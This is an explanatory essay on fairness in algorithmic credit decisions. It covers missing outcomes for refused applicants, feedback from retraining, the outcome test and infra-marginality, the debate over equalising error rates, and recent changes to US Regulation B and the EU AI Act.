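Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent human decisions are useful for machine learning because similar cases get different decisions, so the records resemble an experiment. In Cowgill's model, which he applies to screening job applications, an algorithm can remove the biases of the people it learned from only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it repeats those biases or makes them worse.

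A lender that applies one scoring rule to everyone has removed the variation between loan officers. Contraction can't be used because it starts from a lenient officer's decisions, and the extrapolation has only one data point.

Some variation may survive because many lenders send borderline applications to human reviewers, and if each case goes to the next free reviewer, the assignment is close to random. But the reviewers' disagreements provide no information about applicants whom the software refused before any reviewer saw them. In the running example, these would be the 200 people in group A and the 500 in group B whom the lender refuses outright, so the true positive rates would remain as uncertain as if the law had forbidden lending to these people. Officers at different branches aren't a good substitute, because each sees applicants from a different area.

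Lowering the cutoff can also reveal some of the missing outcomes. If the lender drops it from a score of 620 to 600, repayment by new borrowers who score from 600 to 619 shows how similar people refused last year would probably have repaid. This works only if the economy and the mix of applicants have stayed much the same, and the outcomes for everyone below 600 remain unknown.

Automation makes it easier to approve people at random. Karlan and Zinman's program could only recommend approvals to loan officers, who ignored almost half of them and so left 153 outcomes missing. When software makes the final decision, the lender can add the random draw to the software, and every applicant drawn will get an offer.

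## What happens when a lender keeps retraining on its own decisions?

When a lender replaces its scoring model, the new one is trained on loans that an earlier model approved. By then, the earlier decisions have also changed the applicants. People who repaid have better credit scores, people who defaulted have worse ones, and some people have altered their applications to suit the model. A lender that equalises error rates today can't assume that they will stay equal, or that equalising them will leave the disadvantaged group better off.

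### One round of loans

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how a single round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In their model, borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people whom the lender refuses keep the score they had. The change in the group's average is the sum, over all scores x, of

(share of the group with score x) × (chance of approval at x) × (expected change for a borrower at x).

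The experiment assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. If ρ is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in score is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds.

Suppose a group consists of five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% chance of repaying, and the lender approves the best applicants first:

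| Lender approves | Chance of repaying in the last part approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| Top 40% | 70% | +12 |
| Top 60% | 60% | +9 |
| Top 80% | 50% | +1.5 |
| Everyone | 40% | −10.5 |

The average rises while the lender adds people with a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, and then falls. If the lender approves more than about 82% of this group, the average ends up lower than it began, which Liu, Dean and colleagues call active harm. They also define relative harm, in which the average rises by less than it would have if the lender had maximised its profit.

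If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Left to itself, it would approve only the top fifth of applicants. This would do no active harm, because anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying is also likely to gain points. The same is true whenever the lender's break-even point is above the borrowers'.

A fairness rule can push the lender past the harm threshold. Suppose the lender would approve 90% of a second, much larger group. Most of its profit comes from that group, so under demographic parity it will keep the group's approval rate close to 90% and approve almost 90% of the smaller group too. The smaller group's average score then falls by about 4.5 points. The same rule would help if it raised the smaller group's approval rate only from 20% to 40%, because the average score would then rise by 12 points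 instead of 10.5.

Equality of opportunity can also raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Liu, Dean and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity does harm and equality of opportunity helps, and cases in which the reverse is true. Equality of opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This can happen when a few people in a poorer group have excellent scores and the rest have terrible ones. A profit-maximising lender might approve 30% of that group, including 90% of its good payers, and 60% of the richer group, including 80% of its good payers. The true positive rate is then higher in the poorer group, so the most profitable way to equalise the rates involves approving fewer people there.

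### The credit-score experiment

Liu, Dean and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, to compare black and white people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black people, while equality of opportunity raised it by about as much as unconstrained profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. Such a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it starts with a much stricter cutoff and can relax it further before doing harm.

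The repayment rates in this experiment come from real people, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. Karlan and Zinman's South African experiment offers a rough check. Its marginal loans had a 71.5% repayment rate, slightly above the two-thirds break-even point, which fits the finding that these loans didn't leave applicants with worse scores. But the South African experiment doesn't show how many points a default lowers a score.

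Liu, Dean and colleagues also considered a lender that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Such a lender approves too few of the group's members, so a fairness rule can raise approvals further before it does harm. The researchers suggest that lenders instead maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. This avoids loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but only if the lender can predict score changes accurately.

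These calculations require the chance of repayment at every score, including scores at which the lender approves nobody. The Federal Reserve data supplied those figures, but a lender's own records would not.

### Equal error rates over many rounds

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows groups over many rounds in a model where a person's ability to repay next round depends on whether they can repay now and on the lender's decision. A loan might help someone get established, or it might make them complacent.

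Take two groups in which the lender always approves 75% of good payers and 25% of would-be defaulters, so it satisfies equalised odds in every round. The groups differ only in how much a loan helps someone who would currently default (the numbers are invented):

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved good payers who remain good payers | 95% | 95% |
| Refused good payers who remain good payers | 85% | 85% |
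| Approved defaulters who become good payers | 40% | 20% |
| Refused defaulters who become good payers | 10% | 10% |
| Share of good payers in the long run | 70% | 62.5% |

In group 1, 92.5% of good payers remain good payers from one round to the next, and 17.5% of the others become good payers. The share of good payers therefore settles at 70%, whatever it was at the start. In group 2, it settles at 62.5%. Equal error rates therefore don't make the groups' repayment rates converge, even after many rounds.

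In Zhang and colleagues' full model, the lender also chooses new cutoffs each round, so its error rates change as the groups do. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is always at least one point where the groups' repayment rates could settle, though the rates may swing back and forth instead. The same fairness rule can narrow or widen the difference between groups, depending on how people respond to decisions and how group membership affects their features. The experiments used real datasets but simulated people's responses.

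### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues described this process in general terms, using a "distribution map" that links each model to the population it produces. The lender uses a model, collects data from the resulting population, fits the best model to those data, and repeats. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the population it produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

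One of their examples, a biased coin, translates easily into lending. Suppose half the applicants look strong and half look weak, and a better prediction brings better loan terms, which make repayment more likely. If the model predicts that strong applicants have a chance of repaying s points above 50%, and weak ones s points below, then

strong applicants repay 70% + 0.2s of the time, and weak applicants repay 30% − 0.2s of the time.

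The lender begins by predicting 50% for everyone, so s is 0 and strong applicants repay 70% of the time. It retrains and predicts 70% for them, which raises their actual repayment rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 75% for strong applicants and 25% for weak ones, the values at which predictions match actual repayment rates.

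A stable model may not have the lowest error. Predicting 83.3% for strong applicants and 16.7% for weak ones produces actual repayment rates of 76.7% and 23.3%. These predictions are too extreme, but their average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The error is lower because the predictions make applicants' outcomes more predictable, partly by causing more weak applicants to default. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error after people react "performatively optimal."

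In the example, each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model, because the population's reaction is only 0.2 times the change in the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

εβ/γ.

Here ε measures how far the population moves when the model changes by a given amount. β limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the lender's adjustments to its model, and γ measures how sharply the lender's error rises as its model moves away from the best one. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges quickly to a single stable model. A lender can increase γ by adding a penalty for large coefficients.

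If people react too strongly, retraining can go on forever. Suppose everyone defaults when the lender predicts at least a 50% chance of repayment, and everyone repays when it predicts less. The lender will alternate between predicting 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on the credit histories of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The model settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, and never settled when they were easy to change.

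Later work has weakened the conditions. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo have shown that many ordinary learning methods lead to a kind of stability no matter how the population reacts. However, it is a random mixture of all the models used so far that is stable, rather than a single model, and reaching it can take a great many deployments.

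Stability is also not a fairness criterion. A stable model can have very different error rates for two groups, and retraining then gives the lender no reason to change it.

### Retraining only on approved applicants

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the lender sees outcomes for the whole population. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how badly retraining can go when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants.

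Their counterexample has two kinds of applicants. To make it concrete, say that 10% have a credit card (x = 1) and 90% don't (x = −1). All of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts a repayment chance of

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. The example then works like this:

1. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, it would choose θ = 0. Any larger value lowers the predictions for the 90% without a card, who all repay. With θ = 0, the prediction is 50% for everyone, and the lender approves them all.
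2. Suppose it starts with θ slightly above 0. It now predicts a little under 50% for people without a card, and refuses them.
3. Its repayment records contain only people with a card, all of whom repaid. The larger θ is, the better it fits these records, so the lender chooses B.
4. The next round produces the same records, and the lender stays at B.

The lender has moved as far from the right model as it can. Its true positive rate is 10% instead of 100%. If B is 3, its average log loss is 0.05 among borrowers but 2.75 among all applicants, compared with 0.69 for the right model. Nobody changed their behaviour, so the harm comes entirely from the missing outcomes, as in Kilbertus and colleagues' account of lenders that never explore.

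The example shows only what can happen, and it depends on a very limited model. If the lender could also raise its predictions for everyone at once, it might conclude from its borrowers that all applicants repay. A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would have stayed there.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the related question of what a company can learn about future customers from existing ones when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing customers behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the company's data even though it is wrong. The paper finds that the more the company's predictions change people's behavior, the less it can learn from the resulting data.

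### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to retrain that uses refused applicants' features without assuming whether they would have repaid. The lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. It then chooses a model that performs well even if the true chances are those within the limits that make it perform worst.

Suppose the lender thinks an applicant's chance of repaying is between 20% and 50%, and a candidate model predicts 30%. The model's expected error is 0.53 if the true chance is 20% and 0.78 if it is 50%. The error changes in a straight line between these limits, so the worst case is always at one end. The lender counts 0.78 for this applicant, and the ordinary error for each borrower. (The actual method uses a smooth formula that is never below the worst case, which makes the best model easier to find.)

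This can take the lender further from the model it would choose with complete data if it refuses more applicants or sets wider limits. In the running example, the lender refuses 45% of applicants. If its limits are 10 percentage points wide, the maximum error in one round is a tenth of what it would be with limits of 0 and 100%. Errors can build up over later rounds, but they stay bounded if retraining with complete data would have converged. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that their method settles on one model.

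The method's guarantee doesn't cover the lender's decisions, as the two-point example shows. With limits of 0 and 100%, the formula gives θ = 0.105, very close to the right value of 0 and far from B. But the lender predicts 47% for people without a credit card and still refuses all of them, so its true positive rate remains 10%. A model close to the right one can make very different decisions if many applicants are near the cutoff.

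To narrow the limits, the lender can assume that similar people have similar chances of repaying. If borrowers with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the chance changes by at most one percentage point for each point of score, then people with a score of 50 would repay between 60% and 80% of the time. A lender that uses a strict cutoff can't learn this maximum rate from its own records, because the rate might be different below the cutoff. It needs an expert's estimate, or it needs to approve some applicants at random.

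### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 simulated applicants in each of 400 rounds. They took the initial credit scores and repayment rates from the Federal Reserve data. After each round, scores rose for people with more than a 50% chance of repaying and fell for everyone else. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 50%.

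The researchers first found the stable model by running ordinary retraining with everyone's outcomes visible, then measured how far from it each method ended. The worst-case method came closest, with coefficients an average distance of 0.212 from the stable model's. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of a lender that could see everyone's outcomes. The gap between the upper and lower limits on refused applicants' chances of repaying narrowed quickly to about 10 points. Retraining only on approved applicants ended further from the stable model and had a larger error.

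The doubly robust estimator did worst, and its errors kept growing. A strict cutoff makes each applicant's chance of approval either 0 or 1, so the researchers replaced that chance with the model's predicted chance of repayment, which is a different quantity. The result therefore isn't evidence against using the estimator where similar applicants get different decisions.

The researchers also assumed, in getting the distance of 0.212, that the lender knows how fast the chance of repayment can change. When they instead estimated this rate from 2,000 randomly approved applicants, they got almost twice the true value, and the distance rose to 0.363, but the model's error barely changed. In some versions of the simulation, Chang and Wiens's method matched the fully informed lender's accuracy while ending further from the stable model, so the distance is a poor guide to how well a method predicts.

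The simulated lender also had to keep its average scores similar for black and white applicants, as an approximation to demographic parity. This requirement doesn't depend on applicants' outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether worst-case retraining can achieve equality of opportunity or equalised odds.

### Learning to equalise true positive rates

The same researchers' other 2026 paper, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, does aim at equality of opportunity. Its algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries decisions and adjusts them according to the rewards. The program receives a reward for profitable loans, and a second model predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid.

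Valdrighi and colleagues had shown how errors in those predictions distort the measured gap in true positive rates. SELLF is therefore designed to control both the measured gap and the possible error. If the largest acceptable gap is 5 points, SELLF starts to penalise the program when the measured gap passes 2.5. It adds another penalty when refused applicants look very different from those the program has approved in the past, because predictions about them are then unreliable. The program can reduce this penalty by approving a wider range of applicants.

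SELLF also trains the second model on borrowers from every earlier round, giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom got loans. Pooling the rounds keeps these weights from getting too large, because someone with a 10% chance of approval in each of 20 rounds has an 88% chance of getting at least one loan.

In the lending simulation, applicants had scores from 1 to 10. A score went up by one after repayment, down by one after default, and stayed the same after a refusal. A default cost four times what a repaid loan earned. Each program made 500,000 training decisions, and the researchers then recorded its results over another 10,000. The table leaves out the 1,000 units of money that every program had at the start:

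| Program | Average gap in true positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Three fairness methods that use only borrowers' outcomes | 30–41 points | 627–630 |
| Fairness method that sees everyone's outcomes | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing the weakest applicants outright | 5 points | 326 |

The gap among borrowers is always zero, so the three fairness methods in the second row had nothing to correct and behaved like the program that optimized only for profit. SELLF closed almost the whole gap, but its profit was 61% lower. The last version rejects anyone whose chance of approval under the program is below 25%. It lost less profit and still held the gap to about 5 points, even though it breaks the method's assumption that every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan.

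These results show that a lender can, in principle, learn to equalise true positive rates without seeing refused applicants' outcomes. But the simulated world was very simple, and a real lender would have to pay for defaults while the program is learning. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that using a policy just to learn from it may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences. In their simulation of admissions to a school preparatory programme, which used a different fairness measure, no method met the 5-point target, not even the one that saw everyone's outcomes.

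### Treating blocked applicants as fraudsters

Some institutions fill in the missing outcomes by assuming their own decisions were right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studies a bank that screens online applications for new accounts. If its system flags an application as fraud, the bank blocks it and never learns whether the applicant was honest. The industry commonly records blocked applications as fraud and trains the next model on them.

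Pombal and colleagues treat fraud as the positive outcome, so a false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank blocks. In lending terms, that applicant is a false negative, and a false positive rate of 5% becomes a true positive rate of 95%. The criterion they test, equal false positive rates across groups, is therefore equality of opportunity.

Suppose a bank allows its model to block 5% of honest applicants and records all of them as fraudsters. The next model learns to block people like them. Because the bank's records now count only the other 95% as honest, the new model may block 5% of those as well. By the fourth model, the bank could be blocking 18.5% of honest applicants while its records still show 5%.

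The researchers had more than 500,000 applications to a large bank over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a series of models, moving forward a month at a time and labeling as fraud every application an earlier model had flagged. They then compared each model's apparent false positive rate with the rate calculated from the real labels. The apparent rate was always 5%. Among older applicants, the real rate rose from 8% for the first model to 30% for the last. (The paper also describes a threefold increase for younger applicants but gives their rate as 15% both times, probably a misprint.) The gap between the age groups also widened.

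Setting a separate cutoff for each group, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, made the false positive rates equal in the bank's records, but the real rates still tended to move apart. When the researchers discarded older data, which many companies do to save storage, the recorded and real rates moved closer together, but the gap between groups grew.

In another experiment, they added two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group, and then had the fraudsters learn to avoid detection. The models had come to rely on these features and neglected other useful patterns in the data. They became less accurate and less fair, and the models that had performed best in training were no longer the best or the fairest.

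The main experiment used real applications and fraud labels, so it was more realistic than the lending simulations. But the retraining was simulated, and nobody who applied to the bank was subject to these models' decisions. There is field evidence that predictions can affect outcomes, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites three empirical studies. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their theory with real data on how predictions influenced assignments to job training. Karlan and Zinman tracked real applicants' credit scores, but only after a single round of loans.

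## Which fairness measures can still be computed, and what do regulators ask for?

A lender that can't experiment on its applicants still knows whom it approved and how those borrowers did. For groups A and B in the running example, its records show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Borrowers who repaid | 650 of 700 (92.9%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

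The lender can still calculate demographic parity and predictive parity because neither depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity compares approval rates, and group B's is 0.57 times group A's. Predictive parity compares repayment rates among borrowers, which differ by about three percentage points.

### What approval rates leave open

A ratio of 0.57 doesn't show why group B gets fewer loans. Someone who could see the missing outcomes could work out how much of the 30-point gap comes from different repayment rates. If the lender had applied group A's true and false positive rates to group B, it would have approved 81.25% of the 600 people who would repay and 25% of the 400 who wouldn't, or 58.75% of the group. So about 11 points of the gap come from group B's lower repayment rate, and about 19 come from the lender being stricter with group B than with people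 in group A who would have repaid or defaulted just the same. The lender can't calculate this split because it doesn't know either group's repayment rate.

It can learn more by comparing applicants with similar files, which still requires no outcomes. Suppose the approvals break down like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, strong files | 540 of 600 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
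| Approved, weak files | 160 of 400 (40%) | 130 of 700 (18.6%) |

The lender treats strong applicants alike, so an auditor should read the decisions on weak files first. But the comparison depends on the lender's definition of a strong file. The lender might count a file as strong only if it shows ten years of credit history, even though people with shorter histories repay just as reliably. That rule would keep most of group B out of the strong category for no good reason, and an auditor could not detect this from the matching 90% rates.

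### The outcome test

The outcome test uses borrowers' repayment records to look for prejudice. A lender that dislikes a group will lend to its members only if they are unusually safe, so the members it approves should default less often than other borrowers. The test therefore treats a lower default rate as a sign that a group faced a stricter standard. The test fits what the economist Gary Becker called taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). Becker's definition includes decision-makers who do this out of ignorance.

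In the running example, 7.1% of borrowers in group A default, compared with 10% in group B, so by the outcome test the lender is stricter with group A. Yet the lender refuses 40% of the good payers in group B and fewer than 19% of those in group A.

The test can fail even when a lender has perfect information about risk and holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. It knows each applicant's chance and approves everyone at 80% or above. Two new groups, C and D, apply:

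| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group C | Applicants in group D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 100 | Approve |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | Approve |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | Approve |
| 50% | 300 | 600 | Refuse |

The lender can expect 40 defaults among its 700 borrowers in group C (5.7%) and 42 among its 400 in group D (10.5%). The cut-off is the same for both groups, but more of group C's borrowers are far above it.

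Suppose the lender starts to discriminate by requiring a 90% chance of repayment from group D. It turns away 100 people who would have got loans if they had been in group C. Group D's default rate falls to 7.3% (22 of 300) but remains higher than group C's, so the outcome test still suggests that the lender favours group D.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A lender's standard shows in the default rate of borrowers who barely qualified, but the average default rate mostly reflects borrowers who qualified easily. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers have long known of this problem in tests of human decisions.

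One remedy is to compare only the borrowers nearest the cut-off. If the lender uses the same cut-off for everyone, these borrowers default 20% of the time in both groups. If the lender is stricter with group D, they default 20% of the time in group C and 10% in group D, and the gap reveals the stricter treatment. An automated lender can run this check on borrowers who scored just above its cut-off. The check is harder when loan officers use their own judgement, because nobody knows which borrowers were borderline.

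Even this version works only if the score uses the available information properly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black people and bases its score only on the applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. To add some numbers, suppose that, whatever their race, 90% of applicants from one neighbourhood would repay and 70% from another, where most of the black applicants live. With an 80% cut-off, the bank refuses everyone from the second neighbourhood, including many people whose incomes and credit histories would show them to be reliable. Its black and white borrowers repay at the same 90% rate, so it satisfies predictive parity and passes the outcome test. Comparing approval rates would at least reveal a racial gap that needed explaining.

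This bank's scores are also calibrated, so black and white applicants with the same score are equally likely to default. Lenders often check calibration, and they can check it among borrowers without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The example shows that a lender can still use a calibrated score to discriminate.

### The case against comparing error rates

If researchers could fill in every missing outcome for groups C and D, they would find that the lender violates equalised odds even when it uses the same cut-off for both. It approves 81.5% of the good payers in group C (660 of 810) and 54.4% of those in group D (358 of 658). Its false positive rate is 21.1% for group C and 12.3% for group D.

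Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the fault lies with the criterion. Their argument starts from the costs and benefits of each decision. If a repaid loan earns b and a default loses c, lending pays off on average when the chance of repayment is at least

c / (b + c),

which is 80% when c is four times b. If those costs and benefits are the same for everyone, so is the best cut-off. Groups almost always differ in how risk is spread among their members, so a common cut-off will almost always produce different error rates. A gap in error rates may therefore reveal more about the two groups than about how the lender treats them.

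Closing the gap can harm the people it is meant to help. To approve 81.5% of good payers in group D without changing its decisions for group C, the lender would have to accept about 356 of the 600 people with a 50% chance of repaying, and about 178 of them would default. The lender would lose far more on these loans than it earns on the rest of group D, and the defaulters would have damaged credit records. The lender could instead close the gap by refusing more good payers in group C, but that would help nobody in group D.

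Corbett-Davies and Goel's real-data example uses COMPAS records from Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They treat detention as the positive decision, so their false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom a court detains. Equalising this rate is the same as equality of opportunity with release as the positive decision. They suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. Equalising the false positive rates with the least loss of overall benefit would then require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two figures the other way round, but they write that white defendants face the overly strict threshold.) The court would jail some white defendants whose risk is too low to justify it. If crime mostly harms people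 in the offender's own community, black communities would suffer from the release of high-risk defendants.

Their objection applies to every measure derived from a confusion matrix, including demographic parity and predictive parity, so it still applies to a lender that uses those two because they are the ones it can compute.

### What defenders of error rates can reply

Groups C and D illustrate Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates gives a lender a reason to collect better data. Suppose the lender obtains rent records, which show that half of the people with a 50% chance of repaying actually have a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. With the same 80% cut-off, it now approves 98.1% of good payers in group C and 95.4% in group D, so the gap falls from 27 points to less than three. The original gap therefore depended on what the lender knew as well as on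 the two groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that perfect predictions would equalise the error rates, but consider this a poor guide to realistic cases. In the Broward data, predictions were about as good for black defendants (an AUROC of 0.76) as for white defendants (0.75), yet the false positive rates were far apart. A court could even equalise these rates by throwing information away. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk scores of black defendants less accurate and kept the 25% threshold, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for those scores had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

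*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far decisions depart from a single-threshold standard. It proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin of error, more accurate predictions reduce that departure both overall and in each group, so both sides have reason to want better prediction. But the paper's method for training a model under this standard assumes that the true probability of each outcome is known, and a lender doesn't know it for the people it refuses.

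The best argument for equalising error rates is Hardt and colleagues' point that the lender should bear the cost of its own uncertainty. A good payer in group D who was refused because nobody looked at the rent records has the same complaint whether or not every group faced the same cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly concede this with their redlining example, which shows that a single cut-off is fair only if the score behind it is good. They also accept that different lending standards for different groups might sometimes be justified, for example to improve the distribution of wealth over the long run, but they doubt that equalising error rates is a good way to choose those standards.

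The standard they prefer, the same cut-off on true risk for everyone, also depends on the missing outcomes. To check it, an auditor needs accurate risk estimates both above and below the cut-off. If the 600 refused people in group D include 200 who would repay 90% of the time, the lender is unknowingly breaking the single-cut-off rule, and its repayment records don't show it.

### American law and the effects test

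The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main American law against lending discrimination. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying the Act.

For almost 50 years, Regulation B included an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. Under it, a neutral-looking policy could be illegal if it hurt one group disproportionately, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well in a less harmful way. The idea came from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out most black employees and had little to do with job performance, which made it illegal whatever the company's motives.

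The effects test never required equal error rates. A plaintiff could show disproportionate harm from approval rates alone, but the missing outcomes matter when the lender has to justify its rule. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 620 may say it needs this rule to avoid defaults, but its own records can't show whether a cut-off of 600 would have worked nearly as well, because they don't include repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused.

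In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, which it administers. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July.

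Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A neutral-looking criterion is illegal under the Act only if it works as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people on that basis. A bank that scored people by neighbourhood to keep out black applicants would still break the law, but one that used the same score because its developers hadn't thought to include income probably would not, at least under this Act.

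The legal dispute is over whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language about the effects of a policy. It also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will balance their decisions by race. Opponents point to congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed looking at effects, and to decades of agreement among agencies and courts. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found the Act allows such claims and two more that have assumed it does, but says none of them closely analysed the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will side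 with the agency.

Courts may soon have to decide. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reported a lawsuit by consumer groups on 1 June. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation whose lawyers represent them.

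Federal agencies have stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

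The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still face them, and some state laws recognise them too. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule is likely to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business lending.

### Could a lender equalise error rates if it wanted to?

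A lender that knew every missing outcome would still have trouble using the usual fix, a separate cut-off for each race. Such cut-offs would almost certainly be illegal, because Regulation B's official commentary on statistical credit scoring allows age as a variable under certain conditions but no other protected characteristic. The new rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes for people who would otherwise go without credit. The remaining options are mostly race-neutral, such as collecting better data on everyone or lowering the cut-off for all applicants.

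Proving intentional discrimination doesn't require the missing outcome data. An investigator can compare how the lender treated similar files from different groups, and look for evidence of why it chose its criteria. Industry groups asked the CFPB to say that statistical gaps alone can't prove intent, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts.

The same commentary suggests two ways a lender can check that a scoring system still works. The lender can calculate the delinquency rate among its borrowers in each score range, or compare recent applicants with the population on which it validated the system. The first check uses only outcomes the lender has, and the second uses none. The commentary doesn't mention error rates or the unknown outcomes of refused applicants. Both checks are meant to keep predictions sound, but a lender that knows its borrowers' groups could also calculate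 delinquency rates separately for each group. Comparing people within a narrow score range also avoids much of the infra-marginality problem. If borrowers in group B default less often than borrowers in group A with the same score, the score probably overstates group B's risk. The lender can't calculate delinquency rates for score ranges in which it approves nobody.

### What mortgage records contain

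American mortgage lenders must report their decisions under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The FFIEC, a council of federal financial regulators, has published the 2025 data from 4,782 institutions. The South Carolina Department of Consumer Affairs, which analyses these data for its state, lists the loan's type, purpose and amount, the property's location, the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and gender, the action the lender took and the reason for any denial, but not whether the loan was repaid.

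These records therefore describe refused applicants unusually well, but they don't show whether anyone repaid. Researchers can use them to compare approval rates, including among people with similar incomes who want similar loans. Even predictive parity requires a second dataset, so Elzayn and colleagues had to match mortgage applications to separate repayment histories.

The reasons lenders give for denials can help identify the policy behind a gap in denial rates. If lenders refuse group B mostly for short credit histories, an investigator knows which requirement to question. The stated reason doesn't show whether the requirement was necessary, because the people who failed it never got the loan and so had no chance to repay or default.

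Citing a New York attorney general's report, Rouzer claims that applicants of colour are denied mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Comparing approval rates among similar applications gives stronger evidence than a raw gap in approvals, but a lender can still answer that it considered a factor the comparison left out.

### The European Union's AI Act

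The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that sufficiently represent the people the system will judge, to examine the data for possible biases, and to identify data gaps that prevent compliance. Records of approved borrowers may not sufficiently represent everyone who applies, so a lender that trains only on its own loans should expect to explain how it dealt with the people it refused.

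The Act doesn't prescribe equalised odds, equality of opportunity or any other fairness formula. A lender could respond to Article 10 by reweighting its data, imputing missing outcomes, approving some applicants at random or reporting a range of possible values, and would have to defend the assumptions behind its choice.

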